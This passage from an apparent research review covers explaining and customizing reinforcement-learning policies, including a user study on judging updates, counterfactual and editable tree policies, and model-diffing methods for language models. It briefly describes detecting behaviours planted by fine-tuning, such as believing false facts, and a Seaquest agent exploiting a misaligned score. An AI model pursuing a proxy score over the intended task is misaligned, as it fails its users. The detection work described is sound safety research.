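The last three groups chose which policy to keep. The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed results from 280, excluding those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check.

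In the notice group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board, but only 65% improved its average over the 18 boards. A user who accepted every update would therefore make the wrong choice about a third of the time. The contrast group was significantly better than every other group at choosing the policy with the higher average. The same-board group did best at choosing the better policy for the board it had seen.

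The largest gap appeared when an update had made the agent worse. The contrast group made the right choice in 72.7% of these cases, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group, which therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. When the update was an improvement, the same-board group was better at judging the feedback board, at 89.8% compared with 77.7%.

| | Notice | Same board | Random board | Contrast |
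|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 69 | 62 | 76 | 73 |
| Final agent's average score | 8.11 | – | 9.02 | 9.77 |
| Rating of the agent's skill (4 = equal to one's own) | 3.09 | 3.13 | – | 3.64 |
| Overall satisfaction with the explanation | – | 4.98 | 4.61 | 4.90 |
| "Helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | – | 5.06 | 4.47 | 4.55 |

The same-board group felt best informed about the effect of its feedback, but it was much worse at detecting harm.

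At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a game that determined their bonus. The contrast group chose the agent most often, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the random-board group. The contrast group was also the only one in which people who relied on their agent had significantly better agents than people who didn't.

Judging by the size of the test statistics, the main comparisons treated every choice as independent, although each person made several. The p-values are probably too small as a result, but this is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap. The larger obstacle to using the method is that it selects boards by their scores under the user's full reward, which someone customizing a policy can't calculate without knowing its original reward. Choosing the board with the largest KL divergence might only show the policies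 pressing different but equivalent buttons, and choosing by the add-on reward would show the new preference but not any damage to the old task. The six policies also had deliberately different preferences, whereas a policy with a small modification may look the same as the original on most boards.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

Another way to explain a policy is to ask how little of it would have to change for the result to be different. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, call their method COUNTERPOL. The user names a target return, and the method looks for the policy that minimises

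|J(π̂) − target| + k·KL(π‖π̂)

where J(π̂) is the new policy's average return, π is the original policy and k sets the weight on closeness. The explanation is the difference between the two policies.

Like modification with a KL penalty, COUNTERPOL looks for a good result close to the reference policy, but the user specifies the result instead of the weight on distance. For example, a user could ask for the smallest change that raises the delivery agent's share of trips on route B from 20% to 40%. The resulting policy takes A 52.5% of the time, B 40% and C 7.5%, which is almost exactly the policy that a bonus of 1 for B produced at β = 1. This policy can serve as the new agent, and it also shows the user that the extra trips on B can come from A and C in proportion to their old shares.

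In tests on three standard control tasks, the method came close to every target return, above or below the starting return. It changed a pole-balancing policy with a return of 368 into policies that scored 48, 246 and 454, for targets of 50, 250 and 450. Deshmukh and colleagues also applied it to a two-legged walker that knelt on its right leg. With a higher target, the walker stood upright and moved faster, and with a lower one it knelt more and dragged itself along. This suggests that the kneeling was holding the walker back, though the evidence is the researchers' own interpretation of a few recorded runs.

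With a fixed reference, the KL term often kept the policy from reaching the target. The method therefore replaces the reference with the latest policy after every few updates, so each step is small, but the total change may not be the smallest possible. Moving from a return of 368 to 250 took an average of 1,340 replacements, compared with 108 for the larger drop to 50. If the target is the highest possible return, the method is the same as *trust-region* training, which improves a policy in steps of limited KL divergence.

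Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return in this objective with a behaviour measure. A user could then ask for the smallest change that lowers a car's tendency to crash from 0.7 to 0.1, and see where the car would have to slow down. They haven't implemented this, and they warn that several policies may be equally close to the original. They say the method would need no new runs, but the KL term would still have to be averaged over some set of states.

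### Editing a policy that a person can read

A user who can read a policy may not need to optimise a distance at all. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turn a neural policy into a short Python program of nested if-else rules. The method, INTERPRETER, builds the program by imitation:

1. It removes features of the state that never change. In the submarine game Seaquest, this reduces 172 features to 54.
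2. It adds the difference between each pair of features, so that one rule can test how far the player is from the ball.
3. It fits a decision tree to the neural policy's actions. The tree then plays, the neural policy supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the method fits a new tree to all the data so far.
4. After ten rounds, it keeps the tree with the best score and converts it into a program.

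When Q-values are available, the method can give more weight to states where a bad action does more harm. It can use the log-probabilities if Q-values are missing, but the weighting made little difference in the tests.

Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the neural policy on six of eight Atari games. In Tennis, no single program matched it. On simulated robots, the programs matched the neural policy for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but couldn't control Hopper or another walking robot. Programs with more nodes generally scored higher but were harder to read. The method also needs a list of objects and their positions, and its programs can't include rules about anything missing from that list.

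Seaquest's instructions are to rescue divers, but the score rewards shooting enemies, so neither the neural policy nor the 32-node program brought the divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up whenever the first diver's horizontal position is above zero. Without further training, this edit raised the share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

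Fidelity now depends on two changes, replacing the network with a tree and then editing the resulting program. The replacement may alter actions in any state, even if the tree's score is similar to the network's. The edit changes actions only in states that satisfy its condition, which a person can read from the program. KL divergence isn't useful for measuring the edit because the program is deterministic. The share of visited states in which the new rule applies is more useful, but it doesn't measure later effects. A submarine that surfaces more often will reach different states, so the user still has to run the edited program.

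Reading a program can also expose a fault that doesn't affect scores on the original task. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two are almost perfectly correlated in the normal game, so correcting the test left performance there unchanged. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after each return, the original program's performance dropped, but the edited program's did not. In a survey, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong program higher for interpretability and trust than those of three other methods. These opinions concern one simple game and are weaker evidence than a test of whether people can predict an edit's effects.

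Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, combine editing with a little training. A user watching a bot play a clone of Super Mario Bros. can pause the game and ask why it didn't jump. To change the behaviour, the user selects the features that matter in that situation, an action to try and a goal. The bot practises for 5 to 30 seconds in a small environment with those features, and the system then copies the new actions into every state with matching features. Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning could find and repair faults this way. The selected features explicitly define which states a repair changes, but the user may leave out one that matters. Someone who selects the enemy's distance and forgets the cliff also changes what the bot does at the cliff's edge.

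### Comparing two versions of a language model

*Model diffing* compares two versions of a model to find changes that nobody thought to look for. This helps because people can't read a language model like a short program, and its users can't list every behaviour to test. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens model diffing to the version-control tools programmers use to review changes to their code.

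The simplest approach uses the outputs of the model before and after the modification. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token. A new tendency can shift these scores even on unrelated passages, though it may be too weak to appear in the text the model writes. A user therefore doesn't have to find the rare prompt that triggers the new behaviour.

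Other methods look inside the network. A *crosscoder* learns a shared dictionary of internal patterns, called features, from the activations of the original and modified models. A feature that contributes strongly to one model and weakly to the other may be something that training added or removed. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses crosscoders to predict side effects of fine-tuning. It trains them on about 200 million tokens of general text, separate from the fine-tuning and test data, so the search isn't limited to the task the developer had in mind.

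Small modifications are harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to favour patterns that differ between the two models. The researchers tested it on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, in ten cases where the models had learned a known behaviour, such as believing false facts. The adapted method found patterns that caused the behaviour, and changing those patterns reduced the behaviour. It did better than other dictionary methods but only matched approaches that don't use a dictionary.

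*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between the original and modified models may come partly from how the dictionary was trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is also hard to show that fine-tuning produced a particular feature. One remedy is to train the dictionary in stages, changing the model and the data separately. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that a change in how a model coordinates several skills may not correspond to any single feature. The paper builds the difference from understandable parts, adds them to the original model and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's performance this recovers.

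*IR$^3$* (2026) expresses the difference between a tuned model and its baseline as a reward, the form closest to the one used in policy customization. It compares the two models, infers the reward that would explain the change, and checks the result by training the baseline on that reward. The retrained model scored 4.41 on the true reward, compared with 2.15 for the baseline and 4.55 for the tuned model. In the same test, a model trained to imitate the tuned one closed about two thirds of the gap in reward. Imitation reduced the KL divergence from the tuned model by only 3%, from 0.0458 to 0.0442, so a person judging by that distance alone would conclude that the imitating model had learned almost nothing.
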